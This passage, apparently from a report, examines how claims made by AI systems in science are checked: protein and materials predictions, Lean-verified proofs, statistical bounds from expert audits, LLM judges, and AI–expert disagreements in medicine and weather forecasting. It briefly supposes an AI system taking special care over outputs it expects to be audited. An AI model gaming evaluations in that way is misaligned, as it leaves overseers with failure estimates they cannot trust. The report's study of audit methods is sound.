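Using AlphaFold2's prediction to correct the structure it was being graded against risks circularity, but two findings make this correction credible. The revised structure also agreed better with a separate set of magnetic measurements. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* had already found the original inaccurate by a different method, which compares a structure's rigidity with the flexibility seen in the data. In the same round, AlphaFold2 also disagreed with the laboratory's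 structure of T1027, an enzyme that produces light, but in that case the laboratory's structure fitted the data better. T1027 is flexible, and AlphaFold2 predicts one fixed shape.

Researchers have since used predictions to look for mistakes in the archive. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* identified thousands of probable cases in which amino acids had been assigned to positions shifted along the chain, in structures measured at modest resolution. Automatic correction improved the fit to the experimental data in most cases. A disagreement between a model and a measurement is therefore a reason to re-examine both, which is much easier if the laboratory has kept its raw data.

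### New materials and the A-Lab dispute

Materials databases list huge numbers of compounds that nobody has made. A compound is considered stable if, according to quantum-mechanical calculations, no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. AI has made it much easier to propose crystal structures and estimate their energies, but someone still has to make the compound and identify the product.

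In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's diffraction data, which record how X-rays scatter off a crystal, and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The calculations predict crystals in which each element has its own sites. In about two-thirds of the reported compounds, elements had more likely mixed on the same sites, which would make these compounds known, disordered materials rather than the predicted ones. Other researchers had already reported most of the rest.

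Szymanski and colleagues have since published a correction. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they uphold 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also explain that "new" meant new to the platform that made the predictions. Their corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The correction therefore supports the claim that robots can plan and carry out syntheses quickly, but not the claim to have discovered dozens of materials. Much of the dispute was over what counted as a success, which CASP's organisers and assessors decide instead of the predictors.

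GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of AI-predicted crystals, has had a weaker kind of check. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) assessed the candidates and found little evidence that they were all three of new, credible and useful. Because this was an expert review of a list, it can show that the announcement was overstated, but not how many of the crystals a laboratory could make.

### A laboratory test of 34 predictions

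Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested that sort of question directly by trying to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. They reheated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

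| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a compound not reported before | 3 |
| The predicted structure, nearly ordered, of a type already known for the same elements in other proportions | 1 |
| The predicted structure, in a compound already reported | 2 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version or another mixed solid | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
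| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the targets (9%) met the standard, and one of those is debatable because the database that supplied it had predicted a different structure, while a second database had the right one. The team had tried to exclude known compounds, but later found older reports of four targets in a more thorough search. One of the four was in the standard archive of measured crystals, although a prediction database still labelled it "theoretical". A thorough search for earlier reports is as necessary as X-ray data for claiming a new material.

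A failure in this test is weaker evidence than a success. The team tried one method of synthesis, and a compound that does not form in an arc furnace might form by a slower route. A failed synthesis therefore leaves the prediction partly open, whereas a missed 70% forecast is final. The 9% is best understood as the success rate of quick attempts rather than the share of predictions that are true.

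Success rates at other laboratories have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted, all from one chemical family that chemists understand well, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. A single success rate for "AI materials discovery" would therefore mean little without knowing which kinds of compounds were tested.

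The 34 results also tested a model that estimates from a compound's formula how likely its elements are to mix on the same sites, which is called disorder. It gave at least 14 of the targets more than a 50% chance of disorder, and none of those formed the predicted structure. All six that did form it had a chance of 20% or less. A compound of gadolinium, iron and germanium broke up into other substances despite an estimated 1% chance of disorder. Using the model to filter the targets would have avoided much wasted melting. But the model had also helped to choose some of the targets, so the result needs repeating on a fresh list.

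### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without experiments. No one may be able to judge a long proof on the day it appears, but mathematicians can work through it over the following months, or someone can translate it into a formal language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a small, trusted program to check that every step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't require understanding the proof or trusting its author, so it is independent of the model even if another AI did the translating.

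OpenAI has used both routes. In May 2026, one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, who confirmed it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. The outside check was important because, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had recently been criticized for overstating an earlier model's part in solving other Erdős problems. In August, OpenAI published ten more results with Lean proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for their correctness and credits its system with the arguments.

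A much larger claim followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that the company had announced the result on a call with reporters. OpenAI's statement, dated the same day, links to a manuscript and a Lean version.

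International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. When OpenAI announced the proof, nobody outside the company had verified it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. Their judgment is strong support for the proof but not formal acceptance.

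Understanding the manuscript is taking longer. It runs to 166 dense pages, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult for humans to get any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. A machine check can confirm within hours that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians the ideas they would need to judge the next result in the same area.

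### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean proof certifies the formal statement, which may not be the one people intended. Suppose someone wants to know whether two positive cubes can add up to a third, but the Lean statement requires only that x, y and z be whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³. A system could answer yes by giving 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept the proof, although the answer for positive numbers is no. Lean can also accept a proof that relies on an extra axiom, which is an unproved assumption.

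Small changes in a statement also matter in frontier research. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. International Business Times reports that their result concerned the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity under an outside force. A valid proof about those equations would not have settled the Navier–Stokes prize problem.

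People therefore still have to read the formal statements, but this is far less work than reading the proofs. For the ten August results, OpenAI supplied a file that lists twelve main statements and the axioms each one uses, so a reader can compare twelve statements with the claims instead of checking 249 pages. noze found that the review status in the same file was "agent-reviewed" and that peer review had not begun.

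Checking a proof also doesn't show how a model found it. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, describes rumours among mathematicians about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denied all the allegations. The theorem is equally true whoever had the ideas, but their origins matter when estimating what the model could do on a problem that no human is close to solving, much as leaked answers matter in a forecasting backtest. Even an innocent rumour that a related problem has been solved helps, because it suggests where to look.

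Reports usually omit the number of failures as well. OpenAI said each of the ten August results cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving. Ten successes in 20 attempts would be a 50% success rate, and ten in 1,000 would be 1%. The success rate does not affect whether a theorem checked by Lean is correct, but it matters a great deal when deciding how far to believe the same model's next unchecked argument, particularly since developers choose which results to publish.

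First Proof, a challenge organised by mathematicians, came closer to CASP's design. The organisers posed ten problems and withheld the solutions until AI systems had tried them, so the systems could not copy the answers and everyone knew how many problems there were. Scientific American reports that the challenge highlighted AI's limitations and the effort companies put into it, and that the organisers had found AI systems ready to produce confident proofs. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the set includes the problems that AI systems failed to solve.

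## How much can an expert audit of a small sample prove?

When no experiment or proof checker can determine whether an AI system's outputs are right, its developer can still pay experts to audit them. The experts check only a small sample, so someone has to infer from it how often the system fails on the rest.

### A hundred clean audits

Suppose experts check 100 outputs picked at random from a million and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all the outputs is bad, the chance of picking n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A clean audit of 100 outputs therefore gives an upper bound of about 3%, or 30,000 bad outputs in the million.

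The true failure rate may be far below 3%, but 100 audits can't show that. Lowering the 95% upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits with no failures. At an hour each, that is almost 17 years of full-time work for one expert, and the developer will probably have replaced the model long before then. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 50% more audits. If the experts find one failure in 100 audits, the 95% bound rises from 3% to about 4.7%.

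Drug researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the risk for all patients and for subgroups, such as an age group. The bounds for subgroups are much weaker because the samples are smaller. If only ten of the 100 audited outputs gave medical advice and all ten passed, the failure rate for medical advice could still be as high as 26%.

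When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. To account for thoroughness in an audit where experts catch only a share d of the faults, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). Experts who catch 70% of faults and find none in 100 outputs have shown only that the failure rate is below about 4.3%. The length of follow-up matters for faults that take time to appear, such as a design error that only shows up after a year of use.

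The rule also assumes that every output had the same chance of selection and that the system hasn't changed since. Random selection is easier to trust if it happens after the system has produced its outputs, because then neither the system nor its developer can take special care over the ones experts will check.

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses scientific data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours before writing reports on what it found. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, so nobody can check all its work in a reasonable time. In an audit, independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025).

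The scientists tested each type of statement differently. They tried to reproduce data analysis results with their own code, and they searched the literature to check claims about earlier research. For synthesis statements, in which Kosmos interprets its findings, they judged whether the conclusion followed reasonably from the context. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% confidence interval |
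|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give percentages for the three types. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 102, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

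Synthesis statements did worst, probably not by chance. If synthesis statements were as reliable as the others, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. But 19 statements are too few to distinguish a system whose interpretations are usually wrong from one that gets three-quarters of them right.

The 57.9% also comes from a lenient test, because the scientists were told to assume that the context was correct. If the underlying data analysis was wrong, a conclusion could pass this test and still be false. If a conclusion depends on one data-analysis result and one interpretation, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

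The overall interval of 71% to 86% is probably too narrow. It treats the 102 statements as independent, but they come from just three reports, and statements in the same report share data and reasoning. One of the refuted statements claimed a strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The scientist who checked it suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice, a mistake that could easily affect other statements too. The correction for forecasting questions with a shared cause also applies here. With 34 statements per report and a correlation of only 0.05 between statements within each report, the 102 statements are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 64% and 89%.

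The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. Checking one statement in each of 102 randomly chosen reports would have given a better estimate of Kosmos's accuracy, but the scientists would have had to learn the background to 102 reports instead of three.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not identify the errors in a new report. Mitchener and colleagues say that each of Kosmos's discovery narratives contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, around five of them will be wrong, and a reader who wants to use the narrative still has to find them.

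### Which outputs should experts check?

A simple random sample mostly contains routine outputs. If a system produces 990,000 routine outputs and 10,000 high-risk ones, a random sample of 200 will include about two high-risk outputs. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and samples each group separately. If the auditor checks 100 outputs from each group and finds no errors in the high-risk sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the high-risk group's error rate.

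High-risk outputs are then heavily over-represented, so the auditor has to reweight the results. Suppose the experts find one failure among the 100 routine outputs and ten among the 100 high-risk ones. Pooling them gives 11 failures in 200, or 5.5%, which is far too high. The standard remedy, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each failure as 1 divided by the probability that its output was selected. Each routine output had a 1 in 9,900 chance of selection, so the one routine failure counts as 9,900. Each high-risk failure counts as 100. The estimated total is 9,900 + 10 × 100 = 10,900 failures in a million outputs, or 1.09%.

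This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many audits, but any single audit can be well off. If the experts had not drawn the one routine failure, the estimate would have been 0.1%. Rarely sampled groups make the overall estimate noisy. If a group has no chance of being sampled, no weighting can make the estimate unbiased.

The best way to divide the audits depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. The standard rule for estimating an average as precisely as possible is to sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the quantity measured. With true failure rates of 1% and 10%, about 194 of the 200 audits would go to the routine group. But if the auditor wants to estimate total harm, and a high-risk failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine one, about 194 would go to the high-risk group.

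Auditors can also group outputs by a model's risk score and check the most suspicious ones most often, which finds more failures per hour of expert time. But the failures that the score misses stay in the large group that experts rarely check, so the bound on that group's failure rate improves only when experts audit more ordinary-looking outputs.

### Adding a cheap judge

Developers often have a second language model grade outputs because it can grade all of them cheaply. Trusting this judge without any expert checks is risky, especially when it grades a model better than itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers several models answering yes-or-no questions, each of which correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The models all score the same on the questions the judge gets right. On the rest, the judge marks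 their correct answers as mistakes, so the best model comes last. In a test with real models, Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the MMLU exam questions, judged the ten models with the best MMLU scores and ranked them badly out of order.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small expert audit to correct the judge. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set it out, the estimate of an average is

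average judge score on the unaudited outputs + average of (expert score − judge score) on the audited outputs

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 unaudited outputs, and experts check another 200, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 150 | 6 |
| Experts fail | 26 | 18 |

On the 200 audited outputs, the judge passed 88% and the experts passed 78%, so the judge was ten points too lenient. Subtracting ten points from the judge's overall pass rate of 90% gives an estimate of 80%. This method is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the audited outputs are a random sample and the judge didn't learn from their expert labels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

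The gain in precision is disappointing in this example. The experts' labels alone give 78%, plus or minus 5.7 points. With the judge, the margin is 5.4 points. A bad enough judge would make the margin wider, because its errors add noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With a great many unaudited outputs, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audited ones, and the variance of the estimate is close to

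Var(expert score − λ × judge score) / n

The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the judge's. It is then 1 − r² times the variance with expert labels alone, where r is the correlation between the expert and judge scores. This has the same effect as having n/(1 − r²) expert labels instead of n. That is a third more labels at a correlation of 0.5, nearly twice as many at 0.7, and about five times as many at 0.9.

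In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 79.2% with a margin of 5.1 points. Getting the same margin without a judge would take 256 audits. The judge agreed with the experts on 84% of the outputs, but the correlation was only 0.47. Most of the agreement came from outputs that both passed, and when most outputs are good, a judge can agree often but still be poor at spotting the bad ones. If a model is 99% accurate, a judge that passes everything would agree with the experts 99% of the time but would not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

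*PPI++* claims that a tuned estimate will never be worse than one from expert labels alone. This can fail with few labels, because the auditor has to estimate the best weight for the judge's scores from the same small sample. For scores that follow a bell curve, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method beats expert labels alone only above a minimum number of labels, and always does worse if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the truth.

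Other methods work from the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates how often the judge passes bad outputs and how often it passes good ones, and can let these rates vary by kind of output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several corrections on contests between pairs of models, using expert labels for 10% of the cases. Three of them, including a tuned method, had confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. These intervals were roughly a third as wide as those from the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the true value from the judge's error rates.

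### Why the savings stop at half

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, and the judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if it flags all 100 bad outputs and also flags 100 good ones. Even then, only half its flags are right. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.67, so r² is 0.44 and the expert labels are as useful as 1.8 times as many would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 bad outputs and wrongly flags 50 good ones, r² falls to 0.20 and the factor falls to about 1.25. As mistakes become rarer, the best case approaches a factor of two but never exceeds it.

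The proof first shows that no unbiased method can do better than tuned prediction-powered inference, whose gain is at most 1/(1 − r²). It then shows that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model succeeds.

The limit assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that experts check a simple random sample, and that the method uses only the scores, without modelling which kinds of prompt are hard. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the expert labels can count for at most four times as many.

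In their experiments, the gain in effective sample size was often well below a factor of two. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped in every case, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. In earlier work by other researchers, effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

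This limit is most restrictive for new frontier models, which are often better than any model available to judge them. It also applies to cheap human reviewers, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model. On unsupervisable inputs, the available reviewers' verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so using them does not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

A judge can do better where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with proofs in Lean. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that run explicit checks before giving a verdict, and such a judge could be more accurate than the model it grades even if the two are equally capable. Having plenty of data to train a specialised judge would also help. Stratified sampling does not assume a simple random sample, but when Dorner and colleagues combined it with a judge, the gain over ordinary stratified sampling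 still rarely exceeded a factor of two.

Halving the number of expert labels an audit needs is worthwhile, but it doesn't change what an audit can prove. Even if the same saving applied to the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would need about 15,000 expert labels.

### When the experts are wrong

All these methods treat the expert's verdict as the truth. If experts miss 30% of faults, prediction-powered inference will correct the judge's estimate towards the wrong failure rate that the experts report, and a larger audit will narrow the confidence interval around that wrong rate.

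One way to measure how much experts miss is to hide outputs with known faults among those they check. If they find 35 of 50 planted faults, their detection rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 81%. If 100 audits then find no faults, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.3% at a detection rate of 70%, or 5.4% at 56%. The planted faults must be as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because auditors worry most about faults that nobody knows how to spot.

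When failures are rare, false alarms can make the failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and experts catch 70% of the bad ones but wrongly reject 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 audits they will reject about seven bad outputs and 200 good ones, so the apparent failure rate will be about 20 times the true one. A second review of the rejected outputs can correct most of these false alarms with little extra work, but it won't find the faults that the first reviewer missed.

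Having two experts audit each output reduces the number of missed faults. If each expert catches 70% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%, and 100 clean audits give an upper bound of 3.3% on the fault rate. But experts with the same training often miss the same faults, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a fault. One Kosmos statement said that carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain, has "specialized roles at the bilayer", the double layer of fat molecules in a cell's membrane. The scientist who refuted it admitted possibly reading too much into "specialized", though the statement had other problems. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. It also warns that comparing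 newer models becomes harder as the researchers lose access to the original experts. A change in score between two audits may therefore come from a change in the experts rather than in the model.

Fluent writing may persuade experts to accept claims they would otherwise question. To guard against this in the Kosmos audit, scientists checked data-analysis statements by running their own analyses without seeing Kosmos's code. But they had to read the whole Kosmos report first for context, and they judged synthesis statements from that context alone. The evaluators noticed that Kosmos's claims tend to be too strong, and they rejected eight of its 19 synthesis statements. They didn't accept everything they read, though without a comparison group the audit can't show how many other statements they accepted because of the writing. An auditor could test this by giving some experts the claims in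 plain language and others the original report, then comparing their verdicts. Presentation can also affect model judges' ratings. Dorner and colleagues cite research in which model judges favored longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. Expert labels can correct for this bias only if the experts don't share it.

Auditing a convenience sample, such as short outputs, outputs in a field where an expert is free, or outputs that users have complained about, can do more damage than any of these errors. *Missing data as data* describes a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglary must be rare, but if only 10% have answered, there may be many burglaries among the rest. The rule of three can't correct for this bias, because it accounts only for chance in random sampling.

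A random sample can turn into a convenience sample during the audit. Suppose an auditor draws 120 outputs, the experts cannot reach a verdict on 20 of them, and the other 100 are all correct. The auditor might drop the 20 and report an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but that bound covers only outputs that experts can judge. If all 20 unresolved outputs were wrong, the failure rate in the sample would be 17%. In the Kosmos audit, scientists could answer "unsure", and the developers then reviewed those answers and clarified any badly worded statement so that the scientist could reach a verdict. Clarifying a statement helps when it is vague, but not when the experts don't know the answer, and the outputs that experts cannot judge are often the ones the developer most needed to have audited.

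## When AI contradicted human experts, who turned out to be right?

As AI systems approach expert level, it becomes harder to justify audits that treat the expert's verdict as the truth. When an AI system contradicts an expert, it may have detected something the expert missed, or it may be wrong. The expert would reject the answer either way, so the two cases look the same at the time.

Doctors don't seem to be good at telling whether an AI that disagrees with them is right. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors who use AI. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. In other studies, wrong suggestions from AI made doctors less accurate, even those trained to use it.

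### How often should the AI be right?

For yes-or-no questions, we can work out how often the AI will be right when it disagrees with the experts. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the experts' accuracy, and d the share of questions on which they disagree. In every disagreement exactly one side is right. Let x be the share of all questions on which only the AI is right, and y the share on which only the experts are right. Then

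x + y = d

x − y = a − h

The second line holds because the questions that both sides get right add equally to a and h, and cancel out. Adding the two lines gives x = (d + a − h)/2, and dividing by d gives

P(AI right given disagreement) = 1/2 + (a − h)/(2d)

Suppose the AI is right 97% of the time and the experts 95%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.7% of questions, and the AI will be right in 63% of those disagreements. So even an AI that makes 40% fewer mistakes than the experts can be wrong in more than a third of disagreements.

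If the AI is two percentage points more accurate than the experts and they disagree on only 3% of questions, the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. They make many of the same mistakes, so they disagree less often, and the AI's two-point lead accounts for a larger share of the disagreements.

The result is an average, so it can't show which disagreements the AI will be right about. Calculating it also requires knowing both accuracies on the same set of questions, and with more than two possible answers, both sides may be wrong. But the formula can be rearranged as a − h = d(2P − 1), where P is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, so someone can find out which side is more accurate by settling only the 770 disagreements instead of all 10,000 questions.

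### Heart traces and mammograms

Doctors normally measure how well the heart pumps with an ultrasound scan. The scan gives the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In 2019, Attia and colleagues trained a neural network to identify patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less using only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. According to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, human readers can't extract this information from an ECG. The network identified 86.3% of the patients with an ejection fraction this low and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of the others.

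The network also flagged some patients whose scans showed no heart dysfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* reports that these patients, who seemed to be false positives, had a four-fold higher risk of developing heart dysfunction later. The network had apparently detected early signs of disease that the scans did not show.

Most of the alarms could still have been wrong, impressive as that finding is. If 2% of other patients later developed the condition, a four-fold risk would be 8%, and 92% of the disputed alarms would still be false at the end of the follow-up. The cut-off also created some of the disagreements. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of the false positives were patients with an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, whose hearts were already mildly or moderately impaired.

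Later studies support the network as a screening tool more clearly than as a predictor of future illness. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* tested a medical-device version on 13,960 patients from four US sites. Of the patients it flagged, 30.5% had a low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% of those it cleared. The ultrasound scan therefore contradicted the AI in about seven in ten flagged patients, but flags can still be worth following up because the scan is harmless. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes a European study in which the model had only moderate success at predicting which patients with normal heart function would develop dysfunction. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, set out to pool the randomised trials of such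 screening because its effect on diagnosis in ordinary care remained unclear.

In breast screening, the late evidence comes from *interval cancers*, which are missed at screening and diagnosed either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

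Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. It didn't show that AI lowers the rate, because the interval includes 1. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms.

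The extra cancers are hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much more. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused any harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial's analyses measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

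This uncertainty also affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not show who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed.

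### Hurricane tracks

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts where the storm's centre will be up to five days later. After the season, the NHC compares these forecasts with the "best track", its own reconstruction of the storm's path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, including those of an AI model from Google DeepMind. The table shows the average error, in nautical miles, of the NHC's official forecasts and DeepMind's on the same occasions.

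| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was smaller than the official forecast's by 18% three days ahead in the Atlantic and by 27% four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast did slightly better five days ahead in the Atlantic, but that comparison includes only 59 forecasts. Successive forecasts for one storm also tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

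DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts on storm track but not on wind speed. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones at most lead times in the Atlantic, and less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. A forecaster who had learned to defer to the model on track would have been wrong to defer to it on wind speed too.

NHC forecasters used AI models in real time for the first time in the 2025 season, so the official forecasts were not independent of AI. If DeepMind's forecasts influenced them, the table may understate the gap between the model and forecasters working without AI. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, when DeepMind's model was not available. Average errors also don't show how often the model was closer than the forecasters when the two predicted very different tracks.

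A single storm can give the wrong impression of human forecasters or AI. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the agency that includes the NHC, show that the official track forecast beat nearly all the models but that DeepMind's was about as good as the official forecast or slightly better, so someone could cite the storm as a success for either side.

DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) published figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the season up to 6 September. The model had a lower average track error than the official forecast and all other publicly available models. The season is not over, so these figures are preliminary.

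### Sepsis alarms and Go programs

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, sold a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its predictions with what happened to patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results, which were considerably worse than earlier reports had suggested. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right.

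A doctor who dismissed all of the model's alarms would have been right 88% of the time. Ignoring the alarms would still have been unsafe, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than making an unnecessary check. The model also missed two-thirds of the cases, so staff could not be much reassured by the absence of an alarm.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83% on the same measure. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it uses a different kind of model, trained on local data and on a newer definition of sepsis.

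The updated sepsis model seems to rank patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found scores between 82% and 92%. However, staff received a great many alarms, and few were right. Performance also varied so much between institutions that the study recommends each hospital check the model on its own patients. A hospital therefore can't use results for the older version or from a different hospital to decide how much weight to give an alarm.

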